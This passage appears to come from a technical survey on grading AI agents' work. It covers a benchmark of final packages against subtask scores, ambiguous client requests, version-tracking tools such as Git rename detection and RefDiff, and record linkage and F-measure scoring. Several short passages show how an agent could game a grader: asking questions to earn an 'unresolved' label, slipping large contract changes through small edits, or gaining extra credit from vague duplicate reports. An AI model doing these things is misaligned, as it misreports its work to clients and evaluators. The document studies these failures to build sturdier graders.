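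The evaluators save what the agent submits after each subtask, and a model grades it against the information available at that point. At the end, they grade the final package separately, checking the quality of each file, whether the files agree with each other, and whether the package is ready for the client. They reapply 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria to the final versions and reuse an earlier verdict only if the files, requirements and context are unchanged.

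The final score also includes penalties. Suppose a project has two positive criteria, worth 8 and 2 points, and a 5-point penalty. A package that meets only the first criterion and incurs the penalty scores (8 − 5) / 10, or 30 out of 100. Some serious failures set the whole project's score to zero.

All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, with average gaps of 11.3 to 18.5 points. Claude Opus 5, the best system, averaged 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final package. The final score was lower in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project.

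But the gap reflects more than deterioration in the work, because the final grade also includes new criteria and harsher penalties. For example, Kimi K3's gap falls from 11.3 to 8.0 points without the one project on which it scored zero, and GLM 5.2's falls from 18.5 to 15.3 without its one zero.

The files give more direct evidence that agents lose track of changes, since some agents added the new demand without removing the old one. GLM's due diligence workbook noted the corrected payment but still calculated with the old one. In the interior design project, the client replaced a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the new requirement, but its decision register still listed keeping the dressing table as the current plan, with follow-up actions attached.

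In an audit project, all seven systems met the four criteria about responding to a reviewer's comments. Only four met the criterion for carrying the changes through to the other affected files, and only one met the criterion for making them traceable across files.

Agents can also fix omissions between a checkpoint and handover. In a fraud investigation, Claude scored 0 on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a required workbook. During the third, it noticed this and rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 rows of transactions. Its final package scored 84.1, the highest of any system on that project. The zero was fair because Claude had missed the submission, but it would have been wrong to count the workbook as missing at handover.

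The model that graded these files agreed with experts on 446 of 478 criteria, or 93.31%. The sample came from final packages by a single system, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three of the 11 projects, so it provides little evidence about the subtask grades or the grading of weaker systems' work. The figure also doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects. Because the experts and the model applied the same written criteria, an outdated criterion wouldn't show up as a disagreement.

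### Who should pay for an unclear request?

One objection to grading against the latest request is that it penalizes agents for their clients' ambiguity. In BID-001, even a perfect designer couldn't have preserved a version that didn't exist. The objection is more serious when clients change their minds without saying so. In Drift-Bench++, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, simulated users silently switch goals, and the agent has to discover the current goal by asking. Each question uses up some of the user's limited patience.

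A benchmark like this can usefully show whether an agent keeps up with changes in what its user wants. But if the user never told the agent the relevant part, it would be misleading to say that the artifact failed to meet the request. A grader could instead report two results, one for the request as stated and one for what the user wanted.

Going back to an older request wouldn't solve the problem either. A client who has corrected a payment doesn't want a grader to approve the old amount because the correction was badly worded. If the messages don't make clear which request is in force, the grader should mark the case as unresolved. Pan and Wang recommend separate labels for how complete the delivery is, why the agent stopped, and whether it was right to stop.

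In two assignments, both agents stopped to ask the client. If we mark these as unresolved, Astra has 9 flags and 2 unresolved cases out of 28, and Claude has 3 flags and 2 unresolved cases. Astra still has more flags, but readers can see which cases depend on a decision nobody has made.

An "unresolved" label creates a loophole, because an agent could avoid failing by asking a question whenever the work gets difficult. The grader should therefore accept a case as unresolved only if the information the agent asked for really was missing. A reviewer can often check this. In ECO-001, for example, they can open the product photo and see whether it shows the hanging loop. Unresolved cases should also stay in the total, since the client still doesn't have the work.

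Ideally, agents would clear up the ambiguity before they started. Pan and Wang tested this skill separately, in 40 scenarios where the agent questions a simulated customer. Of the 39 scenarios that both systems completed with a valid score, Astra obtained the necessary information in 36 and Claude in 34. The scenarios weren't connected to the design assignments, so we don't know whether better questions would have led to better deliveries.

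Some ambiguity is likely to remain even when researchers control the whole conversation. IntentFlux built each dialogue around a final request written in advance, but its check of the finished dialogues could recover the intended request in only 95% of them.

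## How do version-matching tools follow code, documents and data through change?

A grader that knows which request is in force still has to find the artifact that answers it, possibly under a new name or in several pieces. Programmers have a similar problem when they try to find out when a bug first appeared, because functions and files change names and places as a program grows. Their tools compare two versions and identify which parts of the new one came from which parts of the old one. Researchers have tested these tools mainly on code, most of it in Java, so the case for using them on an agent's reports and spreadsheets rests on analogy.

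Agents rename and move things, often without saying so. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 14,998 commits, or saved sets of changes, that AI coding agents made to Java projects. A program called RefactoringMiner found refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, in 5,789 of them. Agents stated an intent to refactor in only 3,907 of the 14,998 commits, so they refactored without stating it in at least 1,882.

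### Exact copies

The simplest tool is the content hash. Git, the most widely used system for storing versions of code, identifies the contents of every file by a hash. A grader can therefore find an approved draft by its hash even if it is now in another folder under another name.

*Same File, Different Changes* (Hata, Kula and colleagues, 2021) used these hashes to look for shared files in about 32,000 active software projects. It found nearly 28 million file versions that appeared in more than one project, and over 70% of the projects contained at least one. A shared hash doesn't show which project copied from the other, or whether both took the file from a third. Hashes also can't match a file to an edited copy.

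### How Git detects a renamed file

To connect edited files, Git estimates how similar they are. Git's manual describes the procedure, which runs when someone compares two saved states of a project:

1. Git pairs files that have the same path. The remaining files look as if someone deleted or created them.
2. It pairs deleted and created files with identical contents.
3. If a deleted file and a created one have the same name but are in different folders, Git may compare them before trying other candidates. It accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold somewhat higher than the usual one.
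4. It compares every remaining deleted file with every remaining created file and keeps the most similar pairs above the threshold, which is 50% by default.

The third step saves time but can prevent a better match. If docs/ext.txt disappears and a similar docs/config/ext.txt appears, Git matches the two even if another new file, docs/ext.md, is more similar to the original.

The first step causes a more serious problem for graders, because it can miss that a new file is a revised copy of an old one. In the invented payments example, the agent left payments.csv in place and saved the correction as payments_v2.csv. Git finds no deleted file to match with payments_v2.csv as a rename, so it lists the file as new. Its ordinary copy detection also misses the connection, because it checks only source files that were changed or deleted in the same commit. To find the connection, a grader would have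 to turn on a slower option that also compares new files with unchanged ones.

Git can also treat a new version of a file at the same path as a complete rewrite. With the relevant option on, it adds up the deleted and inserted material and splits the old and new versions into separate files if the total exceeds 50% of the smaller version. If it then finds no other match for them, it rejoins them unless more than 80% of the original is gone. Suppose someone cuts 10 lines from a 100-line document and adds 910. The 920 changed lines exceed the limit of 50, so Git splits the versions, but it rejoins them if it finds no other match because 90% of the original remains.

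Small artifacts are harder to follow. *On Tracking Java Methods with Git Mechanisms* (Higo, Hayashi and Kusumoto, 2020) explains that Git hashes each line, or each 64-byte piece of a longer line, and compares the hashes, so changing one word in a short line counts as changing the whole line. In a three-line function that returns a length, renaming "length" to "height" leaves only the closing bracket unchanged, so the similarity is 1/3.

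A threshold of 30% would catch this rename, but it would also match the old function with a different one that sets the height, because both pairs have a similarity of 1/3. Higo and colleagues instead put every word and symbol on its own line, which raises the score of the correct match to 8/10. They also ignore the brackets that all functions share. This lowers the score of the wrong match from 5/10 to 1/6.

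### Names, callers and structure

Comparing text doesn't work well if someone renames a function and rewrites it at the same time. Origin analysis also uses other clues to decide whether an apparently new function or file is really new or a changed version of an old one. *Using origin analysis to detect merging and splitting of source code entities* (Godfrey and Zou, 2005) extended the method to merges and splits.

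Zou (2003), in *Toward an improved understanding of software change*, describes the process in detail. A person first narrows down the candidates, usually to functions that seem to have disappeared and functions that seem to have appeared. A program then scores possible pairs on one or more of these clues:

- The name score is twice the length of the longest sequence of characters the names share, divided by their combined length. For PgDeleteAttribute and DeleteAttribute, that is 2 × 15 / (17 + 15), or about 0.94.
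- The declaration score compares the names of the inputs that the functions take.
- The metrics score compares five measurements, such as the number of lines.
- The call score compares which functions call each candidate and which functions it calls.

A person checks the best pairs against the source code and the developers' notes, then decides which ones match. A function's callers may have new names too, so each confirmed match helps with the next round.

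Function calls are especially useful for detecting merges. When developers combine two near-duplicate functions, the merged function usually has the callers of both and calls the same functions that each one did. When they combine two functions that did different jobs for the same callers, the merged function keeps those callers and calls everything that either one called.

Zou applied the method to 12 releases of the database system PostgreSQL. Across six major updates, it traced an average of 35% of the functions and files that seemed to have disappeared and 22% of those that seemed new. Nobody knows how many of the others also had a match, so these figures don't measure recall.

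In one of those updates, release 7.0, the developers reorganized the code for dates and times. Of the 21 functions in the new version of datetime.c, 19 came from dt.c, which no longer existed. Most of the old datetime.c had moved to date.c, and the old contents of date.c had moved to nabstime.c. The paths datetime.c, date.c and nabstime.c all existed before and after the update, so a grader that matched files by path would have compared the wrong contents each time.

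*When functions change their names* (Kim, Pan and Whitehead, 2005) combined eight measures of similarity to match renamed functions, with weights learned from matches that ten people had identified in two projects. The algorithm was more accurate than the average human judge, but adding more measures did not necessarily improve it. Record linkage offers a way to set such weights using probabilities.

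### A successor or a piece?

Two functions can be related without one being the successor of the other. Silva and Valente (2017), in *RefDiff*, call a rename or a move a matching relation, because the old function corresponds to the new one. But when a programmer extracts part of a long function into a separate one, the extracted function doesn't replace the long one, which still exists and has its own successor.

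RefDiff allows each function only one match. If an old function has a similarity of 0.5 with one candidate and 0.8 with another, RefDiff matches it to the second, since a programmer can't have renamed one function to two names. But the programmer may have extracted several new functions from the old one, so RefDiff doesn't limit the number of extractions.

The two kinds of relation also need different measures of similarity. For a rename or move, RefDiff divides the material that two functions share by all the material in either, giving rare words more weight. For an extraction, it divides the shared material by the size of the extracted piece alone.

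Suppose an agent moves 20 paragraphs of a 100-paragraph report into an annex, with all paragraphs weighted equally. By the first measure, the shortened report scores 80/100 against the original and the annex only 20/100, so the shortened report is the successor. By the second measure, the annex scores 20/20, which correctly traces it to the original. If the agent had split the report into equal halves, each would score 50/100 by the first measure, and the one-match rule would drop one of them even if the client needs both.

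A single change can cause many errors if a tool doesn't recognize that kind of change. Silva and Valente found that an older tool, Ref-Finder, couldn't detect when someone moved or renamed a whole class (a group of functions and data). It reported the class's members as separate moves, which accounted for 284 of its 382 false reports of moved functions. Similarly, a grader that doesn't recognize a renamed folder may report every file in it as missing.

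### How accurate are the trackers?

Newer tools follow a piece of code through its whole history. *Refactoring-aware Block Tracking in Commit History* (Hasan, Tsantalis and Alikhanifard, 2024) describes CodeTracker, which tracks blocks such as loops and "if" statements. CodeTracker works backward and widens its search only when necessary. It looks first for an unchanged function containing the block, then for the same function with a changed body, then for a renamed or restructured function in the same file, and finally it searches other files. If it finds no match, it marks the block as new at that point.

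HistoryFinder, introduced by Islam and Uddin (2025), in *HistoryFinder*, follows whole functions. The table below compares the tools' precision and recall in finding changes.

| Tool | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefDiff | 448 refactorings made by students in seven projects | 100% | 87.7% |
| CodeTracker | 1,280 code blocks from 20 projects | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Git, by line range | the same 1,280 blocks | 73.7% | 83.5% |
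| HistoryFinder | 200 functions from 20 other projects | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| CodeTracker | the same 200 functions | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Git, by function name | the same 200 functions | 41.3% | 69.0% |

The highest figures come from the most favorable tests. The students' refactorings were deliberate and documented. RefDiff's precision was lower, at 85.7%, on the ten real commits that Silva and Valente used to set its thresholds. The threshold for moved fields (variables that belong to a class) was based on a single example, and in the later test RefDiff found only 27% of the moved fields. A member of CodeTracker's team built the answer key for blocks by confirming or correcting the tool's own output, which may have made some of its errors easy to miss.

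Islam and Uddin's answer key is more independent. They pooled the results of five existing tools, not including HistoryFinder, and two people checked every reported change and looked for missing ones, which took each of them about 300 hours. They also rechecked an older set of 200 functions. They had to correct 40 of the histories in the original answer key and 43 in a version that other researchers had already revised, not counting changes to formatting, comments and annotations. Experts can evidently make mistakes in tracing a function's history even when they have the complete record of changes.

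### Step by step or start to end?

HistoryFinder compares each version of a function with the one just before it. If it can't find a function with the same name and inputs, it accepts the most similar function in the same file if the similarity is above 70%, or in another changed file if it is above 75%. A function can pass this test at every step and still end up very different from the original.

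Suppose an agent revises a report five times, each time replacing 15% of the text with new text of the same length. A grader that treats two versions as the same report when they share at least 50% of their text will match each version to the previous one. But if each round replaces original text and later additions at the same rate, the share of the original that survives falls to 85%, 72%, 61%, 52% and finally 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If the grader compares only the first and last versions, it will conclude that they are different reports.

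Similarity isn't transitive, so A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. The 44% also depends on where the edits fall. If the agent rewrites the same section every time, 85% of the original survives, but if every edit replaces original text, only 25% does.

The right comparison depends on what the grader is trying to find out. To find a deliverable that has moved and changed, the grader should compare each version with the one before it, because a large total change is normal over days of work. To check that the agent preserved a document, it should compare the final version directly with the one the client approved. Otherwise the agent could replace most of a contract through small edits that each look harmless.

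A grader that compares the original directly with the current file to check for lost text should divide the amount of surviving text by the size of the original. Hata and colleagues instead measure retention as the share of the current file that also appears in the original. That is useful for studying how copies evolve, but a contract that has lost half its clauses and gained none would score 100%.

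In step-by-step tracking, one wrong link can spoil all the history before it. Hasan and colleagues note that when a tool loses a block early in its backward search, it also misses all the older changes. If a tracker had a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps, and the errors were independent, it would make at least one error in about 40% of histories. Taking fewer snapshots would reduce the number of steps, but each comparison would then have to deal with more changes at once.

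### Following rows and columns

The figures in the table above don't apply to datasets, which need a different unit of comparison. Rows often have a key, a value that identifies the record, such as an invoice number. A program can match the rows of two versions by key and list which ones the agent changed, added or deleted. In the payments example, it would report that one amount fell from 9,400 to 9,150, however the agent sorted the file. But if the agent renumbers the invoices, every row looks deleted and replaced. The grader then has to match rows by supplier, date and amount, which is a record linkage problem.

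Changes to the columns, or schema, cause other errors. If an agent adds a column of due dates to a CSV file, every line changes, and a comparison of whole lines finds no matches. Changing the line endings or indentation of a whole file has a similar effect. Hasan and colleagues found that such changes made Git lose track of code, and they had to restart its search from those points.

Comparing column by column is safer, but a renamed column can still mislead a grader. For example, "amount" may disappear and "amount_eur" appear. If the values for each key are the same, the agent has probably renamed the column. If every value is 0.92 times the old one, the agent has probably converted the currency, and a grader that treats the two columns as the same will misread every payment.

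A live database may also change after the agent has used it. If the database keeps old values along with the times when they applied, the agent can cite its data by giving the query and the time it ran, and the grader can recover the same rows later. The grader can then compare hashes of the sorted results to confirm that nothing has changed.

Suppose an agent correctly reports on Monday that 412 invoices are unpaid, and customers pay 30 of them on Tuesday. A grader that queries Wednesday's data will find 382 and reject the report. If it queries the data as it stood on Monday, it will find 412.

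### Following passages across drafts

For documents, a program can split both drafts into paragraphs or sentences, score the possible pairs, and keep the best matches above a threshold. An unmatched passage was probably deleted if it is in the old draft, or added if it is in the new one. The program should search the whole draft, because writers often move sections. Hasan and colleagues found that even in code, Git's line tracking sometimes stopped too early because someone had reordered the functions in a file. The program should also let one passage match several, since editors split and merge paragraphs.

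Tools can mismatch short, common passages. CodeTracker once matched an "if" statement with the wrong one because both contained only `return d;`, while the true successor had changed more. Standard phrases in contracts could cause the same error. Comparing neighboring passages, or giving more weight to rare words as RefDiff does, should help.

A passage can change its meaning and still get a high similarity score. "The tenant may not sublet the flat" and "The tenant may sublet the flat" differ by one word in seven, so they would pass any of the 50% to 75% thresholds mentioned above. For text the client has approved, the grader should use similarity only to find the passage and then require the wording to be identical, apart from differences such as spacing.

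### What descent adds to a grade

If a report is missing from the requested folder, a grader can look for a file that descends from the report's last saved version. This can prevent the grader from wrongly rejecting the work, as long as the client didn't need the report in that exact place. CodeTracker and HistoryFinder trace a chosen version backward, so a grader using a similar tool would first have to pick a candidate for the final report and then check where it came from.

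Tracking can also show that protected parts survived a reorganization. In an earlier PostgreSQL update, Zou found that developers had moved 23 functions from one file into six new ones, and that most functions in that reorganization were unchanged. A grader that checked only the old file would have reported all 23 as lost.

Knowing which earlier version a file came from doesn't establish which version the client wants or whether the result is correct. A schedule of 200 payments with one wrong amount keeps 99.5% of its approved rows and may have a fully documented history, but one supplier will still receive the wrong sum. If the agent discards that schedule and builds a correct one from the original invoices, the new file may have no earlier version to trace.

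## What can record linkage teach a grader about uncertain matches?

If no history connects a file to the request, a grader has to rely on imperfect clues, such as the file's name, layout and contents. Statisticians have a similar problem when they combine two sets of records about the same people and the records share no identification number. They call the task record linkage.

Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the first automatic record linkage method to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues set out to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Spellings varied, so one husband was Ayad in the marriage record and Ayot in the birth record. No single detail was reliable, but the program combined names, initials and birthplaces to find about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. In 1969 Fellegi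 and Sunter turned this approach into a formal theory, which is still the basis of most statistical record linkage.

### Weighing the clues

In the invented payments example, the request describes a schedule at payments.csv with certain columns and a corrected amount of 9,150. A grader can treat this description as one record and each file in the workspace as another. A file matches the description if it is the agent's answer to the request, even if that answer is wrong.

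The comparison vector, γ, lists which clues agree. For a file with the right path and columns but without the corrected amount, γ = (1, 1, 0). Each clue has two probabilities:

- m is the probability that the clue agrees if the file is a match.
- u is the probability that the clue agrees if the file is not a match.

An agent can save its answer in the wrong place, so m is usually below 1. A clue can also agree by coincidence on an unrelated file, so u is usually above 0. A clue that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the file's weight, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

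Here are some invented values:

| Clue | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.00 | −2.25 |
| Columns (schema) | 0.95 | 0.30 | +1.66 | −3.81 |
| Corrected amount | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.17 | −3.17 |

A file's columns can give strong evidence against a match but only weak evidence for one. Only 5% of true answers lack the right columns, while 30% of the other files have them.

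The grader adds the weights because it assumes the clues are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. The probability of a whole pattern is then the product of the separate probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

The old draft at payments.csv scores 4.00 + 1.66 − 3.17, or about 2.5. The corrected schedule at payments_v2.csv scores −2.25 + 1.66 + 3.17, or about 2.6, so the clues barely distinguish the two files.

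Weights can also depend on which value the records share. Binette and Steorts explain that two records with the name Xander are more likely to match than two with the name John. Similarly, finding 9,150 in a file is better evidence of a match than finding 0.

### Which files should a person review?

Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses two thresholds. The grader links a file to the request if its weight is above the upper threshold, dismisses it if its weight is at or below the lower one, and sends anything in between to a person. With thresholds of 5 and −2, the example has these results:

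| Path | Columns | Amount | Weight | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.8 | 68.4% | 0.15% | Link |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.4 | 3.6% | 0.35% | Review |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2.6 | 17.1% | 2.85% | Review |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2.5 | 7.6% | 1.35% | Review |
| No | No | Yes | −2.9 | 0.9% | 6.65% | Dismiss |
| Yes | No | No | −3.0 | 0.4% | 3.15% | Dismiss |
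| No | Yes | No | −3.8 | 1.9% | 25.65% | Dismiss |
| No | No | No | −9.2 | 0.1% | 59.85% | Dismiss |

The grader wrongly links 0.15% of non-matches and wrongly dismisses 3.3% of matches. It sends 28.3% of matches and 4.55% of non-matches to review, including both payment files.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for fixed values of the two error rates, this rule minimizes the probability of sending a pair to review, as Sadinle (2016) explains in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*. It does so because the patterns with the highest weights contain the most matches per non-match. A grader could avoid reviewing the old draft by linking every file with the right path and columns, but it would then wrongly link 1.5% of non-matches, ten times as many as the rule does.

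The theorem is about finding the file, so its two error rates are not α and β, which describe the final verdict.

A designer can instead set the thresholds by cost, as Tepping proposed in 1968. This requires a match probability, which depends on how likely a match was before anyone looked at the clues. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. The calculation multiplies these odds by 2 to the power of the weight:

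- For payments.csv, the odds are 5.63/4, or 1.41 to 1, which gives a probability of about 0.58.
- For payments_v2.csv, the odds are 6/4, or 1.5 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.60.

If a wrong decision is as bad as having to do ten reviews, review is the best option whenever the match probability is between 10% and 90%. Both files are well inside that range.

A reviewer may also not know whether two records match. Binette and Steorts describe two records of deaths in El Salvador's civil war, one for Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and one for "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and municipality. The records could refer to the same man or to a father and son.

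Review also can't help with files that the grader never considers. Large linkage projects save time through blocking, which means comparing only records that share some detail, such as a postal code. A grader does the same when it looks only in the requested folder or only at CSV files. If the agent saved its answer as a spreadsheet, a grader that looks only at CSV files never gives it a weight.

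### Two files for one place

The two payment files have match probabilities of 0.58 and 0.60, which add up to 1.18. If only one file can be the agent's answer, the sum can't exceed 1. The error comes from assessing each file separately.

To correct it, the grader can compare three possibilities: the answer is payments.csv, payments_v2.csv or neither. Suppose their prior probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%. Multiplying the first two by the files' likelihood ratios gives 0.2 × 5.63 = 1.13 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.20, while the third stays at 0.60. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 38%, 41% and 21%.

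When there are several deliverables, the grader has to assign files to all of them together. In 1989 Jaro proposed choosing the set of links with the highest total weight, while allowing each record at most one partner. Suppose a client wants a payment schedule and a summary, and the agent leaves two files with these weights:

| File | As the schedule | As the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
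| B | 5 | −4 |

A grader that picks the pair with the highest weight first will choose A as the schedule and have no plausible file left for the summary. Choosing B as the schedule and A as the summary raises the total weight from 6 to 10. Jaro then applied the usual thresholds to the chosen pairs, because the best available match may still be a poor one.

Sadinle goes further by building the one-to-one limit into the statistical model and allowing uncertain records to stay unresolved. Every possible mistake has a penalty, which should be largest for matching a record to the wrong partner when the right one exists, because that also leaves the right partner without its match.

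Suppose that review costs 1, missing the answer costs 10, linking a file when neither is the answer costs 10, and choosing the wrong one of the two costs 20. With the probabilities above, the expected costs are:

- 1 for sending the case to review
- 7.9 for linking neither file
- 9.7 for linking payments_v2.csv
- 10.3 for linking payments.csv

If no reviewer is available, the decision with the lowest expected loss is to link neither file, even though there is a 79% chance that one of them is the answer. This caution makes sense when wrong links would corrupt a database, but a grader that treats "no match" as "no deliverable" would turn the decision not to link into a false reject.

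The one-to-one limit can also be wrong, as when the agent splits a report into a main text and an annex, or when the request calls for several alternative scenarios. It also assumes that neither set of records contains duplicates. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (Christophides, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2019) treats linking two collections without duplicates as a different task from finding duplicates within one. A workspace full of backups requires both, so the grader should first group copies and versions into artifact families, then decide which family answers the request and which version is current.

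### When clues repeat each other

Suppose the grader adds the file's name as a fourth clue, with the same m and u as the path. Any file at the requested path also has the requested name, so this clue adds no information about the old draft. But the formula adds another 4 points, which raises the draft's weight from 2.5 to 6.5 and its match probability from 0.58 to 0.96, so the grader now links it without review. The weight of payments_v2.csv falls to 0.3 because the grader penalizes it twice for the same difference.

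Official statistics have the same problem. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019) of Statistics Canada point out in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* that a person's first and last names are not independent, and that assuming they are has led to biased estimates of linkage errors. Models can include such dependencies, but some then have too many unknowns to estimate, however large the sample. In fifty years, only a handful of studies had used such models successfully without labeled examples.

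The assumption isn't always harmful. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 comparison in which a model that allowed for dependencies between clues linked records more accurately when the clues were weak, but made little difference when they were strong. According to *Quality assessment in data linkage*, published on the UK government's website, rankings by weight are also relatively resistant to errors in the model, while match probabilities require stronger assumptions. A grader can therefore trust a ranking of the likeliest files more than a match probability such as 0.96. In the payments example, though, counting the name twice also ranks the wrong file first.

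Many linkage programs estimate m and u without labeled examples, by dividing the pairs into one group that mostly agrees and another that mostly disagrees. Sadinle warns that the procedure finds two groups even if there are no matches. If an agent delivered nothing, a grader using this procedure could mistake its most promising scratch files for deliverables.

Winkler found from experience at the US Census Bureau that the procedure works well when more than 5% of the pairs are matches, matches are clearly separated from non-matches, typing errors are rare, and some clues can make up for errors in others. A workspace with forty files and one deliverable fails the first condition because only 2.5% of its pairs match. Estimating m and u from earlier runs in which people had identified the right files would be safer.

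### Matching across time

Over a long project, the right file may differ from its earlier versions in almost every clue. Li, Dong and colleagues (2011), in *Linking Temporal Records*, studied this problem with records of inventors and researchers, who move and change employers. They use two measures, which they call decay:

- Disagreement decay is the probability that one person's value changes within a given time. If it is high, a different value is weak evidence against a match.
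- Agreement decay is the probability that two different people share a value within a given time. If it is high, the same value is weak evidence for a match.

The weight of each clue is 1 minus the relevant decay. In one of the paper's examples, two records five years apart have a name similarity of 0.9 but list different employers, so the employer similarity is 0. With equal weights, the overall similarity is 0.45. But if the disagreement decay for employers over five years is 0.9 and the agreement decay for names is 0.05, the employer weight becomes 0.1 and the name weight 0.95. The overall similarity is then (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) / (0.95 + 0.1), or about 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8.

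The program learns disagreement decay from labeled histories by checking how long each value lasted. Suppose two people changed employers after four and five years, while three others had been with theirs for one, two and three years when the records ended. Only the first two histories are informative at four years, because the others are too short. One of those two people had changed employers by then, so the decay at four years is 1/2. This method assumes that the records show each change when it happened, but Li and colleagues found in an extended version (2012) that relaxing the assumption gave very similar results.

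Decay can also merge too much, because almost any two records with similar names look compatible after enough years. Li and colleagues therefore process records in time order, and compared three ways of grouping them:

- Early binding adds each record to the most similar existing group, or starts a new one if no group is similar enough. It never revisits a decision.
- Late binding keeps a probability for every possible group and decides at the end.
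- Adjusted binding starts from either result and reconsiders each record, including against groups that began later. It favors groups in which the values change consistently and without long gaps.

Their example shows why the order matters. Dong Xin had moved from the University of Illinois to Microsoft, but one of his 2009 papers still listed Illinois. Early binding assigned that paper to a different researcher, Xin Luna Dong, and because of this mistake it failed to link her own later papers to her. Late binding kept her papers together but split his into three groups. Adjusted binding grouped all the papers correctly.

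On 1,871 patent records from 359 inventors, adjusted binding had precision above 0.9 and recall above 0.8. Its F1 score was 15% to 27% higher than that of methods that ignored time. The gain was 11% to 22% when the records gave only the initial of the last name, and 37% to 43% on 72 difficult records of researchers with names like Xin Dong. Decay without the new ways of grouping raised recall considerably but lowered precision a lot.

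For agents' files, counting edits or client messages may be a better way to measure time than counting days. If the client has just corrected an amount, a different amount is weak evidence that two files belong to different families. A shared generic name such as output.csv becomes weaker evidence that two files belong to the same family as the agent reuses it for other jobs. Like version tracking, though, this method would probably put both payment files in the same family without showing which is current.

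### How to score a matcher

A workspace with forty files and ten deliverables has 400 possible pairs, of which perhaps ten are matches. A program that links nothing is right about 390 of them, so its accuracy is 97.5%. Researchers therefore usually report precision (P), recall (R), or their harmonic mean, the F-measure:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Hand and Christen have criticized this measure for years. With Kirielle, they show in *A Review of the F-Measure* (2023) that it can also be written as a weighted average:

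F = pR + (1 − p)P, where p = P / (P + R)

The weight on recall, p, depends on the results of the method being evaluated, so two methods can get different weights on the same task. The relative importance of missed matches and wrong links should depend instead on what the user needs.

Christen and colleagues give an example with 300 true matches:

| | Wrong links | Missed matches | Precision | Recall | Weight on recall | F |
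|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 12 | 105 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.592 | 0.769 |
| Method 2 | 148 | 20 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.412 | 0.769 |

A grader using method 1 would often report that a deliverable is missing, while one using method 2 would often open the wrong file. Both methods have an F score of 0.769, which doesn't show this difference, so Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F.

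In an earlier paper, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) proposed F\*, a version that is easier to interpret. It divides the number of correct links by the number of pairs that match, that the program linked, or both. In the example, F\* is 195/312 for method 1 and 280/448 for method 2, or 0.625 for both. F\* always ranks methods in the same order as F, so it doesn't help decide which kind of error matters more.

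Scoring pairs can also be misleading when the goal is to find groups. Nanayakkara, Christen and colleagues argue in *Evaluation measure for group-based record linkage* that precision and recall are unsuitable for this because they assess individual pairs. Suppose an artifact family has ten versions, which form 45 pairs. A grader that leaves out one version loses nine of those pairs but still has 80% recall, even if the missing version is the final one, which is the file it needed.

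### Crediting each finding once

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) applies one-to-one matching to AI agents that test software for security flaws. The grader compares the agents' reports with a list of flaws that experts have already found. An agent may describe one flaw twice, or so vaguely that it could be any of several on the list.

To score the reports, a model first compares each one with every known flaw and marks all plausible matches. A program then finds the largest set of these matches in which each report and each flaw appears at most once. Repeated reports of one flaw therefore can't earn extra credit, as long as the model matches them only to that flaw.

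Conde and colleagues checked the scoring on 50 reports labeled by security researchers. Of these, 25 each matched a different flaw on the list, and the other 25 were false alarms. Over three runs, the model they chose, GPT 5.4 Mini, misclassified an average of about one report per run, treating a correct report as a duplicate. This is encouraging, but the sample apparently contained no real duplicates, so it barely tested the problem that one-to-one matching is meant to solve.

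Finding the largest set of links also resolves uncertain matches in the agent's favor. Suppose an agent describes one flaw twice in vague terms, and the model decides that each report could match either of two flaws on the list. The program will credit the agent with both flaws, although it found only one. A weighted assignment like Jaro's could avoid this if it dropped weak links, but the model would have to rate how plausible each link is.

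The list may also be incomplete. If the experts missed a real flaw, a report of it counts as a false alarm until someone adds the flaw to the list. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review the unmatched reports, update the list and rerun the scoring. An entry worded generally will match almost anything in its category, while a very specific one may exclude a correct report that relies on different evidence.

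### Can a model judge check a match?

A grader can ask a language model whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, instead of calculating weights. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) tested this on entity alignment, which is record linkage for knowledge graphs (databases of things and the relations between them). They used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, three general-purpose models that all now have successors. The pairs came from general databases, such as DBpedia and Wikidata, and from two medical vocabularies.

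In the main test, the judge saw two entries and another system's decision, "match" or "non-match", and rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported that decision. Ravideshik and Kejriwal then calculated how often a correct decision scored higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges' results ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, or from 0.14 to 0.53 without the DBpedia and YAGO pairs. Telling the judges to reason through the evidence in eight steps didn't solve the problem.

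The judges did much better when they had to predict whether the entries matched without seeing the decision. The corresponding figure was 0.98 to 1.00 on general databases with pairs from one alignment system, and 0.93 to 0.95 on medical pairs. The judges had much more difficulty with the other system's pairs from DBpedia and YAGO, where the names are nearly identical.

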